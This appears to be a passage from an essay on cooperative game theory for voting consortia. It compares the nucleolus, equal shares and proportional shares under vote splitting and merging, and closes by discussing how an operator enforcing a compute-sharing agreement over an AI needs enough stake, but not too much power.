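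Under simple majority rule, a large holder can gain by splitting. If A, B and C hold 45, 40 and 15 of 100 votes, any two of them can win, so the nucleolus gives each 1/3. If A divides its votes into blocks of 23 and 22, B can win with any one of the other three blocks, and those three can win without B. This is the apex game with B as the large player. The nucleolus now gives B 2/5 and each of the other blocks 1/5, so A's two blocks together get 2/5. A and B each gain 1/15 of the prize, though only A split its votes, and C's share falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

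Holders can lose control by merging. If B and C, two of the small holders in the apex game, merge into one holder with two votes, any two of the three remaining holders can win. The merged holder gets 1/3, less than the 2/5 that B and C had between them, and the third small holder's share rises from 1/5 to 1/3. If all three small holders merge, however, they win every vote and take everything.

Aziz and colleagues prove that, under the Shapley value, a player who splits in two can't quite double their share but can lose most of it. They also show that deciding whether any split would help is NP-hard. That protects large voting bodies a little, but a holder in a group of five could try every split in an afternoon.

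A contract can block these manoeuvres by counting all entities under common control as one holder. This requires establishing who controls whom, which is routine for company lawyers but harder when a state has influence over a nominally private firm.

### Equal shares and shares in proportion to votes

Two simple rules need no game theory and always give one answer that anyone can check. One gives every signatory an equal share, and the other divides the prize in proportion to votes, roughly as coalition parties divide ministries. The table compares them with the nucleolus for the holders with 45, 40 and 15 votes, in that order, before and after A splits its votes in two.

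| Rule | Before A splits | After A splits |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |
| Equal shares | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| In proportion to votes | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 |

Equal shares protect small holders best, as long as nobody can create new holders. Splitting or merging holdings doesn't change proportional shares, because the total number of votes stays the same. But proportional shares depend on how the founders assigned the votes, and votes can be a poor guide to influence. *The nucleolus of large majority games* (2014) mentions Luxembourg's early position in the Council of what became the European Union. Luxembourg had one of 17 votes, and a qualified majority took 12. The other five countries each had an even number of votes, so no group of them could have exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote never decided anything. A proportional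 rule would have given Luxembourg 1/17, while the nucleolus would have given it nothing.

The reverse problem is more likely to break up a small consortium. The holder with 15 votes is as useful to a partner as the one with 45, and under a proportional rule it has the most to gain by leaving. The founders can avoid this by assigning votes that match actual influence, which here means one vote each. In the apex game the votes already match influence, and the proportional rule and the nucleolus both give A 2/5 and each of the others 1/5.

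The rules also differ in how much a coalition could gain by breaking them:

| Votes | Rule | Who could gain most | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 40, 15 | Nucleolus or equal shares | Any pair | 0.33 |
| 45, 40, 15 | In proportion to votes | The holders with 40 and 15 | 0.45 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | Nucleolus or in proportion to votes | Any minimal winning coalition | 0.40 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | Equal shares | The large holder and one small one | 0.50 |

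By definition, the nucleolus minimises the largest gain that any group could make by breaking the agreement. This is the best argument for it as a rule, because that gain determines how strong the enforcement has to be. Suppose a data-centre operator has a contract to give each of three equal firms a third of the computing time. Two firms that took all of it would gain the remaining third, so they could offer the operator up to that third's value to ignore the contract. The operator must therefore stand to lose more than that by accepting.

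The operator must not have too much power either. If it could switch the AI off whenever it liked, it would have a veto and could demand a share for itself. An operator with only a narrow duty to apply a fixed formula would have less to bargain with than one with a general power to judge what is fair.
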